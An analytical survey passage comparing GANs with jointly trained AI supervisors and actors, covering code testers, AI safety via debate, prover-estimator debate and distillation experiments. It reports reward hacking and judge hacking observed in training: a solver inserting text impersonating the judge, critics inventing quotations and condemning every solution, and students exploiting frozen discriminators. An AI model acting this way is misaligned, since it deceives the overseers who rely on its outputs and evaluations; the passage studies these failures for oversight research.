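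Running a program against a test shows only whether the two agree. Suppose a tax rule grants an allowance to each person, but the program writer and the test writer both read it as an allowance for each household. The program will pass every test and overcharge couples. A reference solution would expose the mistake only if its author had read the rule correctly.

If the known tests miss a bug, a tester can go unrewarded or even lose points for finding it. In one Code-A1 example, a program had to find every set of three numbers in a list that add up to a target, without repeating a set. An early program passed all eight of the dataset's tests although it sometimes repeated a set. The trained tester found the bug with the list [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1] and a target of 0. If CURE's rule used those eight tests as the known ones, the faulty program would count as correct. A test that exposed the bug would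 then earn nothing at best, and would lose points if any program already marked wrong passed it. The reference solution avoids this problem because it gives an answer for any input, including those the known tests don't cover.

Even with a perfect reference solution, tests check only what they compare. Code-A1's tests compare a function's return value with the expected one. A function that calculated the right tax and also copied the taxpayer's details to a public file would pass these tests.

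### Measurable goals in a world of other models

Barak ended the 2022 exchange by recommending concrete, measurable goals for each component instead of a contest over the number of bugs. These results mostly support that advice. The designs that worked reward things a computer can measure, such as whether a test is valid and which programs it catches, and Code-A1's tester got worse when it was rewarded only for difficulty. The program writer also learned nearly as well from a fixed goal as from one that changed with the tester. Training on known tests slightly beat UTRL and came within about one point of Code-A1.

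The tester fits Christiano's reply better. He argued that each component has to do its job in a world where other AIs do the other jobs, and a tester's job is to catch the mistakes that a particular program writer makes. UTRL's tester fell from 0.626 to 0.375 with no change to its own weights. The tester trained separately to imitate known tests was clearly worse. Researchers can also get mistakes from elsewhere. *ATGen* (2025) uses faulty programs from GPT-4o-mini, and *TestSmith* uses automatically planted bugs. This avoids training a program writer at the same time, but the tester may be unprepared for one that makes different mistakes.

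Christiano's main concern was what happens when people can't tell which component is right, and none of these studies tests that. Their goals are measurable because someone had already solved each problem or written reliable tests for it. A company that commissions new software usually has no finished solution to check against. Code-A1 suggests using agreement among several programs instead, which has the same weakness as a majority vote. If most programs for finding the largest number started at 0, the tester would earn its reward for rejecting the correct one.

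## Debaters trained before a judge who knows less

A company without a reference solution still needs someone to judge the work, and that person may know less than the models. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed helping the judge by training two models to argue with each other. (The second author is the Paul Christiano of the 2022 exchange.) The debaters are the actors, and the judge is the supervisor.

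Both debaters answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so each debater gains only what the other loses. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to decide whether Bob is right about the express service, rather than compare every beach and climate. After training, the company can use the opening answers and skip the debate.

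The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues say only experiments can settle. They hope that, if the claim is true, both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium. They also hope that gradient training finds such an equilibrium and stays near it. Otherwise the debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to answer dishonest arguments, and lose to the next one they face.

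A theorem about optimal play gives some support to these hopes. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below a million. She must also say how many are below 500,000. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob points to that half. After 20 halvings they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues proved that debates of this kind can settle a far larger class of problems than the judge could solve or check alone.

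The theorem assumes that Bob always knows which half is wrong, that the judge decides the last point correctly and doesn't stop early because one side already sounds right, and that any evidence the debaters reveal is genuine. In a small test that met the last of these assumptions, two agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a program that had to classify it. With six pixels, the program's accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent.

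### A false step that nobody can find

Bob can find which half of Alice's count of the primes below a million is wrong because a computer can count those primes in moments. With much larger numbers, he may know that Alice is wrong without being able to locate the error. Beth Barnes described this problem, called obfuscated arguments, in 2020. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues illustrate it with the factors of a large number in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*.

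Suppose someone multiplies two secret primes of 300 digits each. A quick test shows that the product is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. Alice falsely claims that it is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 up to its square root into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Nine of these claims are true and one is false, but neither debater knows which one.

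Bob must dispute one range, so he has a one in ten chance of picking the right one. Alice then divides that range into ten, and so on. It takes about 300 rounds to reach a single number, and the chance that Bob picks the right range every time is about 1 in 10³⁰⁰. The judge checks whether the last number divides the product, correctly finds that it doesn't, and declares Alice the winner.

A more careful judge wouldn't help, because this one made no mistake. A more suspicious judge would reject good arguments too, since an honest Alice could divide up the factors of a real prime in exactly the same way. (Here Bob could simply show the judge the quick test, but the example stands in for claims where he has no such shortcut.)

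The bad outcome is stable because Bob can't do better without factoring the number, and telling the truth would raise Alice's chance of winning by at most 1 in 10³⁰⁰, a difference too small for any training run to detect. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, obfuscation also emerged naturally in earlier experiments. One remedy, doubly-efficient debate, requires the debaters to write out the entire argument in a form that people can check. For a large program, that would mean documenting how and why every part works.

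### Betting on the estimator's mistakes

In prover-estimator debate, Alice is now the prover and Bob the estimator. Bob's job becomes easier because he only has to estimate how likely each step is to be true, rather than find the false one.

The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim under debate is true. The prover then splits the claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives probabilities for those. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and the debate continues with that subclaim until a person can judge the last one. In each round, the prover's reward is

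w × s × (z − p)

Here p is the estimator's earlier probability for the disputed claim, and s is 1 if the prover calls it too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. To get z, a computer draws random answers to the new subclaims, using the estimator's probabilities. z is 1 if the disputed claim would be true given those answers, and 0 otherwise. In the last round, a person's judgement replaces the draw. The weight w grows each round, and the estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The prover also gets a small reward at the start if its answer matches a draw from the estimator's first probability.

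In the factoring example, the estimator can give "this number is prime" a probability of 0 and each range a 90 per cent chance of containing no factor, assuming exactly one range contains a factor. These probabilities are consistent with each other, so the prover can't gain from a contradiction between them. Suppose the prover says that the 90 per cent for one range is too low, and the truth about that range then comes out. With a weight of 1, the prover gains 0.1 if the range has no factor and loses 0.9 if it has one. Since the prover doesn't know where the factor is, its average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. The prover would have earned the starting reward by answering truthfully.

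But an estimator could dishonestly give the same probabilities when the number really is prime. It would be completely wrong about the main claim but off by only 10 percentage points on each range. After three rounds, the error would be 0.1 percentage points, so an honest prover would get very little reward for pointing it out.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong, however the errors are correlated. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims to be true has a ρ of 10. Suppose instead that an argument concludes that most of 300 studies find a drug works, because 200 of them do. About 50 of the 200 would have to be flawed to overturn the conclusion. If a random 50 are always flawed, each of the 200 has a one in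 four chance of being wrong and the conclusion always fails, so ρ is 4.

By the main theorem, an honest prover who can answer every subclaim of a stable argument earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any estimator, where d is the depth of the debate. For every prover, some estimator keeps the prover's average payoff below its share of correct answers times 1/ρ^(d+1), plus a small margin. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest prover earns at least 1/256, while some estimator can hold a prover that is right 60 per cent of the time to about 0.6/256. The limit on the prover's payoff holds even for unstable arguments, so the protocol rejects a correct but unstable argument rather than accepting an obfuscated one.

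The prover's answers are therefore nearly always correct at any approximate Stackelberg equilibrium where the prover leads. But to guarantee 90 per cent accuracy with the values above, the prover must have answerable arguments for all but about 1 question in 12,800, and stable arguments for all but about the same proportion. Each extra subclaim per round also multiplies the bound on the estimator's computation by eight. Two subclaims multiply it by 64 and ten by about a billion, so the 300 studies would have to come up in small groups.

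The proof shows that a good estimator exists but not how to train one, because the procedure that constructs it needs the correct answers. The theorem also doesn't correct systematic errors in human judgement. An earlier preprint defined stability differently, which made its main theorem wrong. The July 2026 version fixes this.

### Why the prover can lead

In the prover-verifier game, a prover that moved first gained by withholding receipts, because it had to argue for approval even when a claim was invalid. A prover in this debate chooses which answer to defend, so it can always defend the true one. Against a good estimator, its payoff depends on how often its answers are correct, and withholding evidence doesn't raise that payoff.

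A more technical reason is that the proof constructs a separate estimator for each prover, which it can do only once the prover's strategy is fixed. An honest prover with a stable argument loses nothing by committing first, because it wins against every estimator.

### Training debaters against a fixed judge

Most early experiments prompted models to debate without training them to win. Anthropic (2023) reported in a progress update that an early attempt at training did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, were the first to report an improvement. They trained the judge separately from the debaters, who argued about short stories that the judge couldn't read. They compared debate with a single adviser, who was equally likely to argue for the right or the wrong answer.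 In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael reported that stronger debaters significantly improved the judge's accuracy, while stronger single advisers did not.

Those debaters had to defend whichever answer they received. In newer experiments, one model chooses its own answer, so researchers can measure whether training improves the answers. In *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve competition mathematics problems and, in a separate role, to criticise its own solutions. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which they never updated, judged the debates. Accuracy rose more than with a single adviser but less than when the reward came from known answers.

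At the same time, the judge got worse. After the first 50 steps of one debate run, its agreement with the truth fell sharply because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. Sometimes it agreed with the solution at first and attacked it only in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

The solver could still improve because training compared its attempts at the same problem with each other. If the judge accepts 20 per cent of correct solutions and 5 per cent of incorrect ones, correct solutions earn more reward than the average attempt. The results come from one run of each design, and Wells and colleagues spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the adviser prompts.

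Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used a more capable model and harder mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A smaller, frozen judge cast eight votes. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. They also trained one solver without a critic and another that was rewarded for matching the known answers. Peak accuracy on new problems was 72.6 per cent without a critic, 74.7 with one and 77.3 with known answers.

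The critic made a bigger difference after accuracy peaked. Without one, the solver's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, as in ordinary overoptimisation. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90 per cent of its solutions did this by 30 per cent of the way through training, and the judge's verdicts became less correlated with the truth. With a critic, the correlation stayed stable for much longer and accuracy remained close to its peak.

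Slower training may explain some of this. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. But they also checked whether the players were still changing by pairing each solver with slightly earlier and later critics, and each critic with slightly earlier and later solvers. After about 40 per cent of training, neither side improved consistently, and there was no clear cycling. The pair seems to have settled, though this test can't rule out a better strategy that differs more from the ones they had learned.

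The good result depended on limiting the critic to between 50 and 150 words. Without a limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. Even a critic prompted to confirm correct solutions learned to find fault with them, because it was rewarded only for rejections.

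It is unclear how much the critic needs to learn during training. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, frozen critics were no better than no critic. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) found no clear benefit from optimising both sides rather than optimising only the solver against a fixed critic. However, it used best-of-n sampling in place of training, which can only find arguments that the starting model already produces occasionally.

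In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) made the first attempt to train a prover and an estimator together. They used Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and questions about long texts. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent and the prover hardly changed during training. They attribute this failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and gradient training, and say that the failure doesn't refute the theory.

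I think the experiment is weak evidence about the game's equilibria, because the players barely learned to play it. The prover's subclaims often had little to do with the original claim, and the prover received at most about 20 updates in the main run. In addition, the estimator learned from stronger language models' labels rather than from the zero-sum payoff in the theorem.

### How the task is divided and how well the judge judges

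The experiments support Christiano's view that both the division of the task and the quality of the judging matter, and one of them shows that a better division can partly make up for a weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. A critic then helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped more, bringing the solver's accuracy close to what it had reached with the normal judge and a critic. With the normal judge, adding a reply did not help.

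Dishonesty also worked better against the weakened judge. When the solver couldn't reply, the critic often invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and this easily swayed the judge. Debate may not help a judge at all below some level of ability. In experiments with prompted debaters, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate beat a single adviser only when the judge was above such a level.

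All of these judges were language models, and people may judge differently. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar science and technology, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent with debate but did not improve with a single adviser. Results with language models as judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85 to 90 per cent in one test, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85 to 79, though that drop may be due to chance.

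The human result is encouraging, but guessing alone would give 50 per cent. Carro and colleagues also prompted their debaters rather than training them, and people might do worse against a critic that had learned to invent quotations during training.

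## How a GAN differs from a supervisor and an actor trained together

The judges in the debate experiments stayed fixed, whereas a GAN's discriminator learns at every step. Barak drew a comparison with GANs in 2022, and Christiano replied that the dynamics would be very different when AI systems check each other's work. Several systems fall between a GAN and an actor with a supervisor, and they help show which differences matter.

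### One formula for two kinds of training

Pfau and Vinyals (2016), in *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods*, wrote both kinds of training as the same two-level problem:

x* = argmin F(x, y*(x)), where y*(x) = argmin f(x, y)

"Argmin" means the choice that makes a loss smallest. The judging model (the discriminator or critic) is x, with loss F, and the acting model (the generator or actor) is y, with loss f. The judging model minimises its loss assuming that the acting model will give its best response, y*(x). Neither loss measures how well the two models do together, so ordinary gradient descent can oscillate or collapse onto a poor solution.

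In both cases, only the judging model receives outside information. The discriminator gets real images and the critic gets rewards, and the acting model learns from what the judging model passes on. Pfau and Vinyals made the match exact by describing a GAN as a reinforcement learning task. The actor sets every pixel of an image. The environment then picks at random between this image and a real one, and the reward is 1 if it picks the real one and 0 otherwise. The actor must not see the real image, because it could then copy it. The critic uses a GAN's loss, and the actor doesn't update when the environment picks the real image.

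The environment picks at random in this task, so the average reward is 0.5 whatever the actor draws. The critic can't learn this from examples alone, and it gives a higher value to whatever features predict a reward. Suppose real photographs are sharper than the actor's images. The critic raises the value it gives to sharpness, and the actor draws sharper images. Sharpness then stops predicting the reward, so the critic lowers that value again. Pfau and Vinyals trace the conflict in a GAN to the actor's inability to change its reward, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning an actor that follows a good critic earns more.

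A later paper on two-level problems, *Beyond backpropagation* (2022), draws the same contrast between a critic that helps the actor and a discriminator that the generator has to fool. But it puts the generator on the outer level, facing a perfect discriminator, while Pfau and Vinyals put the discriminator on the outer level, so the formula doesn't determine which one moves first.

It also doesn't make a supervisor into a critic, since a supervisor's score is the reward itself and not an estimate of it. A more useful question is whether the actor can change the outside signal. A GAN's generator can't, because a program records where each image came from, and a better image doesn't alter the record. In the tax example, the raters read the answer itself, so the actor can win their approval either by getting the rule right or by stating a wrong answer confidently enough. The actor and supervisor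 can therefore cooperate in a way that a generator and discriminator can't, but the actor can also learn to mislead the people who supply the signal.

Pfau and Vinyals also compared the tricks each field used to stabilize training. Pausing one model when it gets too strong had helped in both fields. Replay buffers, which store old outputs so that the judging model keeps training on them, had helped actor-critic methods, but when they tried one in a GAN, the generator never learned to produce correct samples, even for simple distributions.

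### A person who tries to be easy to imitate

Christiano's mimicry proposal on Arbital keeps a GAN's discriminator, here an evaluator called Eva, but replaces the fixed collection of real data with a person, Hugh. Hugh and the AI system, Arthur, each try to pass for the other. Christiano intended this for tasks that are much harder to do than to recognise as done well.

Suppose Hugh is a tax adviser who normally settles difficult questions by phoning a friend at the tax office. Arthur can't phone anyone, so Eva can always tell them apart. If Hugh instead finds the rule in the published guidance and quotes it, Arthur has a chance of learning to do the same. In a GAN, the real images are fixed, so they can't become easier for a weak generator to imitate.

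Hugh, who always does the task properly, is the game's only standard of quality. If Eva can tell success from failure, Arthur can't pass for Hugh while failing. Neither AI system is rewarded for an answer's effects in the world, so Arthur has no incentive to manipulate a measurement of those effects. Christiano thought this made a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely.

The drawback is that Arthur learns only behavior in the "intersection" of Hugh's and Arthur's abilities. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, the intersection contains no way of moving. Training stalls when Hugh can find no way of doing the task that Eva would attribute to Arthur, and Arthur can find none that Eva would attribute to Hugh. Hugh also has to understand Eva's verdicts well enough to adapt to them, which may require detailed feedback or explanations. Based on experience with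 GANs, Christiano also expected that Eva and Arthur would need roughly equal abilities.

The outside signal would keep arriving after training but would take less effort to provide. Most of the time, Arthur would act without interruption. Occasionally, the system would pause before Arthur's action took effect, and Hugh would choose an action without seeing Arthur's. Eva would then guess who chose each action, gaining a point from Arthur if right and losing one if wrong.

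### A discriminator as an agent's reward

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, used a discriminator to train an agent to act like an expert. The discriminator takes a situation s and an action a, from either the expert's recordings or the agent's practice, and estimates the probability D(s, a) that the pair came from the agent. The agent's loss for each pair is log D(s, a). This is −0.69 when D = 0.5 and −2.30 when D = 0.1, so the agent lowers its loss by acting more like the expert.

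This differs from an ordinary GAN in that the agent receives only a score, because no gradient passes through the physical world, and each action affects which situations come next. But the agent still tries to match a distribution, which is how often the expert takes each action in each situation. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) restates the objective as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the agent's frequencies and the expert's, with an extra term that favours varied actions. Apart from that term, the ideal outcome is the same as in the 2014 GAN, so replacing a gradient with a score doesn't by itself turn a GAN into a different game.

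A discriminator may learn to rely on features unrelated to the task. Zolna and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, found that this happens when the discriminator has few recordings and detailed images, and that it makes the agent perform worse. Suppose an expert's recordings of stacking blocks all come from the morning, and a robot practises in the afternoon. At first, the discriminator can tell the robot from the expert by both the stacking and the light. As the robot's stacking improves, the discriminator has to rely more on the light, so the robot's reward depends less on how it stacks. Zolna and colleagues constrained the discriminator to patterns that matter for the task. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) still warned that an agent can converge to situations that don't correspond to any meaningful behaviour.

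The fault comes from labeling recordings by their origin, because any difference between expert and agent then predicts the label. When raters instead compare two attempts by the same robot in the same light, the supervisor can't use lighting to predict their choices. Raters may have their own biases about what looks good, such as the preference for polish in the tax example.

### Language models that learn from a teacher

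In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) applied the GAN idea to distillation, which trains a small student model to reproduce what a larger teacher can do. Their method, GAD, used only the written answers of its teacher, GPT-5-Chat. The discriminator receives the teacher's and the student's answers to the same prompt and learns to score the teacher's higher, using the same Bradley–Terry loss as RLHF. The score it gives the student's answer is the student's reward.

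Ye and colleagues compared a discriminator that kept learning with a frozen one. For the frozen version, they first trained the student to imitate the teacher's answers. They then froze the student and trained a discriminator on its outputs for two passes through the data. Finally, they froze the discriminator and trained the student using its scores. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting the discriminator with answers of up to 1,300 tokens. They saw no sign of this with the discriminator that kept learning, in a schedule of about 2,400 steps including the warm-up.

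The frozen GANs of Farnia and Ozdaglar showed the same contrast, but here the model being trained is a language model and receives only a score. This is good evidence that a judge that keeps learning can limit overoptimisation, but the stability may be a little overstated. On the main test, the 7-billion-parameter student's answers averaged 414 tokens, compared with 329 for the teacher and 320 for a student trained by plain imitation. Ye and colleagues also chose which checkpoints to report partly by whether the answers were an acceptable length.

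In tests with GPT-4o as the judge, the 14-billion-parameter student scored 52.1 and the teacher 51.7. Warming up both the student and the discriminator helped. The 7-billion-parameter student scored 50.8 with the full method, 49.7 without its own warm-up, and 49.0 without the discriminator's. Plain imitation scored 49.2. A discriminator larger than the student gave slightly worse results than one of the same size, which fits Christiano's expectation about equal abilities.

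### What a discriminator's score measures

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, worked out what the best possible discriminator rewards. For a prompt x and an answer y, its score is

r*(x, y) = log[τ(y|x) / q(y|x)] + c(x)

Here τ is the teacher's probability of giving the answer, q is the probability of the answer among the student outputs that the discriminator trains on, and c is the same for every answer to the prompt. In their example, the teacher gives answer A 80 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent, while the student does the reverse. A scores log 16, or about 2.77, higher than B. The two scores are equal when the student matches the teacher.

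The score therefore measures how much more often the teacher gives an answer than the student does, not how good the answer is. Suppose the teacher misreads a tax rule 20 per cent of the time and the student only 5 per cent. The wrong answer then scores about 1.56 higher than the right one, so training against an ideal discriminator would lead the student to make more mistakes. A supervisor that scored answers against the tax rule would rate the right one higher.

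The formula also shows why the reward is unstable, since q changes whenever the student does. If the student stops making a mistake, the discriminator no longer trains on it and may forget it, so the student can then make it again. Ma and colleagues drew half of each discriminator batch from a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons, while the student still learned only from fresh answers. In one run, the number of times the discriminator did worse than chance fell from six to one. The students' average scores rose by 1.0 to 2.0 points over GAD, depending on the student and the judge. GAD did less well here than in the original paper, beating plain imitation by only 0.1 to 1.9 points with the Qwen student.

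A pool like this resembles the replay buffer that failed for Pfau and Vinyals, and the formula suggests a reason for the difference. Suppose the student already matches the teacher at 80 per cent A and 20 per cent B, but half of the discriminator's batch comes from a time when the student gave A and B equally often. Then q is 65 per cent for A and 35 per cent for B, and A still scores 0.77 higher than B. The student therefore starts to give A more than 80 per cent of the time, at least until the pool catches up. That is an error if the aim is to reproduce a distribution exactly, but it does no harm if A is the better answer.

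Apart from such dips, GAD's discriminator was mostly far from the ideal GAN equilibrium, where it would do no better than chance. In the run that Ma and colleagues measured, it correctly distinguished teacher from student 89 per cent of the time on average, while the student was improving by outside measures.

### One model as policy and critic

*Escaping the Verifier*, by Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), describes a similar game called RARO, in which one language model plays both roles. As the policy, it reasons about a question and answers it. As the critic, it compares this answer with an expert's and either says which one is the expert's or declares a tie. On mathematics, the critic earns 1 for correctly identifying the expert's answer and 0.55 for a tie. The policy earns 1 if the critic mistakes the policy's answer for the expert's and 0.6 for a tie.

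The critic can declare a tie, which is its best choice whenever it is less than 55 per cent sure. After about 150 steps, it declared ties for around 70 per cent of pairs. Without this option, a critic facing a perfect policy could only guess, and the policy's reward would be noise.

The option to declare a tie can also make training collapse. If the critic can't beat 55 per cent, it does best by declaring a tie every time. Every answer then earns the policy 0.6, so the policy has nothing to learn from. This happened when Cai and colleagues stopped the critic from reasoning before its verdict.

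In the experiments, the closest counterpart to the frozen discriminator was a critic without a replay buffer, which trained only on the latest answers. The policy apparently cycled through tricks that the critic could no longer detect. The critic's reward swung widely after about 300 steps, and it too ended up outputting only ties. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on mathematics was 35.4 per cent, no better than plain imitation (35.7) and below the full method (41.3). A critic therefore has to train on old outputs as well as new ones.

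Sharing weights did no visible harm. The shared model reached 41.3 per cent and two separate models reached 39.4, which is too close to show a real difference. The shared verifiers that learned to accept everything had no outside check on their verdicts, whereas each of RARO's pairs automatically has a correct label, because the source of each answer is known. With 7 billion parameters, RARO reached 57.5 per cent on the same mathematics, compared with 49.3 for the best alternative without a verifier and 66.2 for training on known answers. With GPT-5 as the judge, RARO's poems beat the experts' 25 per cent of the time, compared with 5.9 for the best alternative of that size, though the rewards oscillated during training.

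### The cases side by side

The table compares an image GAN with five kinds of training in which a learned model judges a language model. "Self-verification" means that a model checks its own answers.

| | Image GAN | Learning from a teacher or expert | RLHF | Prover and verifier | Self-verification | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Outside signal** | Real images | Written answers | Raters' comparisons | Known answers | Known labels, tests or nothing | The judge's verdicts |
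| **Target** | Distribution | Distribution | Quality | Quality | Quality | Quality |
| **What reaches the actor** | Gradient | Score | Score | Score | Score | Score |
| **Judge trains on current outputs** | Yes | Yes | When new labels arrive | Between rounds | Usually | No |
| **Conflict of interest** | Complete | Complete, except for ties | Partial | Only in the sneaky role | Often none | Complete between debaters |
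| **Who moves first** | Usually neither | Neither | Depends on the schedule | Verifier, in each round | Neither | Judge |
| **Shared weights** | No | GAD no, RARO yes | Usually no | No | Yes | Debaters only |
| **Capability gap** | A larger discriminator can add variety | Equal sizes did best in GAD | Raters may know less than the actor | A smaller verifier did best | None | Judge is weaker |
| **Typical failure** | Cycling, missing modes | Irrelevant features, forgotten tricks | Overoptimisation, errors that raters share | Attacks that the verifier misses | Accepting or rejecting everything | False or one-sided criticism |
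| **How people notice** | Looking at samples, counting duplicates | Odd lengths, outside judges | Better-informed raters | Attacking a frozen verifier | A separate test | Known answers |

### Which lessons from GANs transfer

The GAN lesson that transfers best is that a model trained against a frozen judge can learn to exploit it, as image generators, GAD's student and RLHF policies all did. The remedy is to keep training the judge, but this transfers fully only to setups whose target is a distribution, where new outputs can be labeled correctly without extra work.

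Cycling can also occur outside GANs, because the spiral in the two-number GAN requires only two learners with opposing objectives. RARO behaved similarly when trained without its buffer. The standard remedy, a penalty on the discriminator's slope, is harder to apply to language models because words, unlike pixels, don't vary smoothly. Reusing old examples has helped stabilize their training instead. Where the learners' interests conflict only partly, as in RLHF, cycling may be less of a concern than settling early on a quality like polish.

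In both settings, it matters how good the generator or actor is when joint training begins. Image and video models now often start adversarial training after their outputs are plausible, and GAD's warm-up serves the same purpose.

With networks of unlimited capacity, the 2014 GAN game has its equilibrium only where the generator matches the data. This guarantee doesn't carry over when the target is quality. A reward model can predict its raters perfectly, and a policy can do as well as possible by those predictions, while its answers to tax questions are wrong. More ratings from the same people wouldn't change that, so scale also helps less than it does in a GAN.

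Missing modes, which count as mode collapse in an image generator, can also be acceptable in an actor. In a small experiment by Ye and colleagues, the teacher's outputs had several peaks and the student could form only one. Plain imitation spread the student's outputs across the teacher's whole range, while GAD concentrated them on a peak the student could reach, which Ye and colleagues count as an advantage. A tax question may need only one good answer, and Pfau and Vinyals note that an actor with full information always has a best policy with no randomness. Lost variety can still hurt an actor during training, as it did when Wolf and colleagues' policies failed to recover from an earlier round of overoptimisation.

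Advice about the two models' relative sizes may even reverse from one game to the other. GAD worked best with a discriminator as large as the student, whereas Kirchner and colleagues' game failed with a verifier as large as the prover. Neither result is firm, but together they give little reason to expect a rule about balance in one game to hold in the other.

The last row of the table may matter most in practice. When a GAN generates a face with three eyes, anyone can see the error, and engineers can stop the run. But a supervisor that checks tax answers is needed mainly because readers can't easily tell when those answers are wrong.

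### The case for treating them as one problem

There is a serious argument that these differences are superficial. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016) showed in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* that one method of learning a reward from an expert's behaviour is mathematically equivalent to a GAN whose discriminator also receives the generator's probability of producing each sample.

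In the formula from Ma and colleagues, the ideal score is log τ − log q, plus a constant. If the discriminator has access to q, it can add log q back, which leaves log τ plus the constant. In the example with answers A and B, A then scores log 4, or about 1.39, higher than B, however the student behaves. If experts choose better answers more often, log τ is a standard of quality derived only from a distribution. With this score, the student in the tax example, which misread the rule less often than its teacher, would no longer score higher for misreading it.

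RLHF then looks like a variant of the same game. GAD's discriminator and a reward model use the same loss, and they differ only in whether the winning answer in each pair comes from a teacher or is chosen by a rater. We would expect the same failures and remedies in both, and researchers have found roughly that for frozen judges and forgotten examples.

This argument is convincing wherever there are enough expert examples of good work. In one of RARO's tasks, the policy had to combine four numbers to make 24, and every expert answer was correct. Any wrong answer therefore came from the policy, so a critic that learned to check the arithmetic could often identify the expert's answer. The policy solved 54.4 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 57.7 per cent when a program checked the answers instead. For such tasks, imitating the distribution of expert answers is nearly the same as meeting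 a standard.

In 2022, Christiano worried about work that people can't do themselves and can barely judge. Nobody can supply expert answers for such work, so it has no equivalent of a GAN's real images, and even Hugh would be no help, which leaves only the raters' choices. An actor can change those choices by improving its answers or by making them more persuasive. Experience with GANs is a poor guide to which will happen, because a generator can't change where an image came from.

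## Predicting where a jointly trained pair will settle

If experience with GANs can't tell us whether an actor will improve its answers or only make them more persuasive, we need another way to predict this before training. A useful prediction is specific enough to be proved wrong. It includes which outcome the pair will reach (a good equilibrium, showy answers, a cycle or a stall), when they will reach it, and how far true quality will then differ from the measured reward. For the tax example, we might predict that the pair will settle on showy answers by week 10, when the supervisor will approve 90 per cent of them and a tax expert would approve 40 per cent.

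### What theory rules out

One approach is to write down the game and compute its equilibrium. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) gives strong reasons to think that no efficient method can do this for every game. The paper covers zero-sum games in which one player chooses x to lower f(x, y) and the other chooses y to raise it.

Such a game may have no exact solution. Suppose both players choose a number between 0 and 1, and f is (x − y)². The first player lowers f by matching the second, and the second raises it by moving away, so one of them can always gain by moving. Daskalakis and colleagues therefore looked for approximate local equilibria, where neither player can gain more than ε by moving at most δ. In the example, x = y = 0.5 qualifies for ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.1, because a move of 0.1 gains the second player only 0.01.

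If f is smooth and δ is small enough, such a point always exists, but finding one is PPAD-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in the class PPAD. Problems in this class always have a solution, but no known method solves all of them efficiently. Finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary game is also PPAD-complete. Daskalakis and colleagues also considered methods that, like gradient training, learn about f only by evaluating it and its slope at chosen points. For some functions, the number of evaluations these methods need grows exponentially with the number of parameters. A single learner that minimises a smooth loss has a much easier task, since halving ε only doubles the standard upper bound on the evaluations it needs.

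A single learner can measure its progress by its loss, which falls during training. When two learners train together, one's step can undo the other's, so they lack a shared measure of progress. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) links this lack to the cycling seen in practice.

Bernasconi and Castiglioni also proved that the problem remains hard when each player chooses freely within its own range. The 2020 proof did not cover this case. It needed a constraint tying the two players' choices together, as if a supervisor's weights had to stay close to the actor's, and real networks usually have no such constraint. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) found that with constraints of this kind, the problem can be hard even for an objective as simple in form as the smallest GAN's product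 ψθ.

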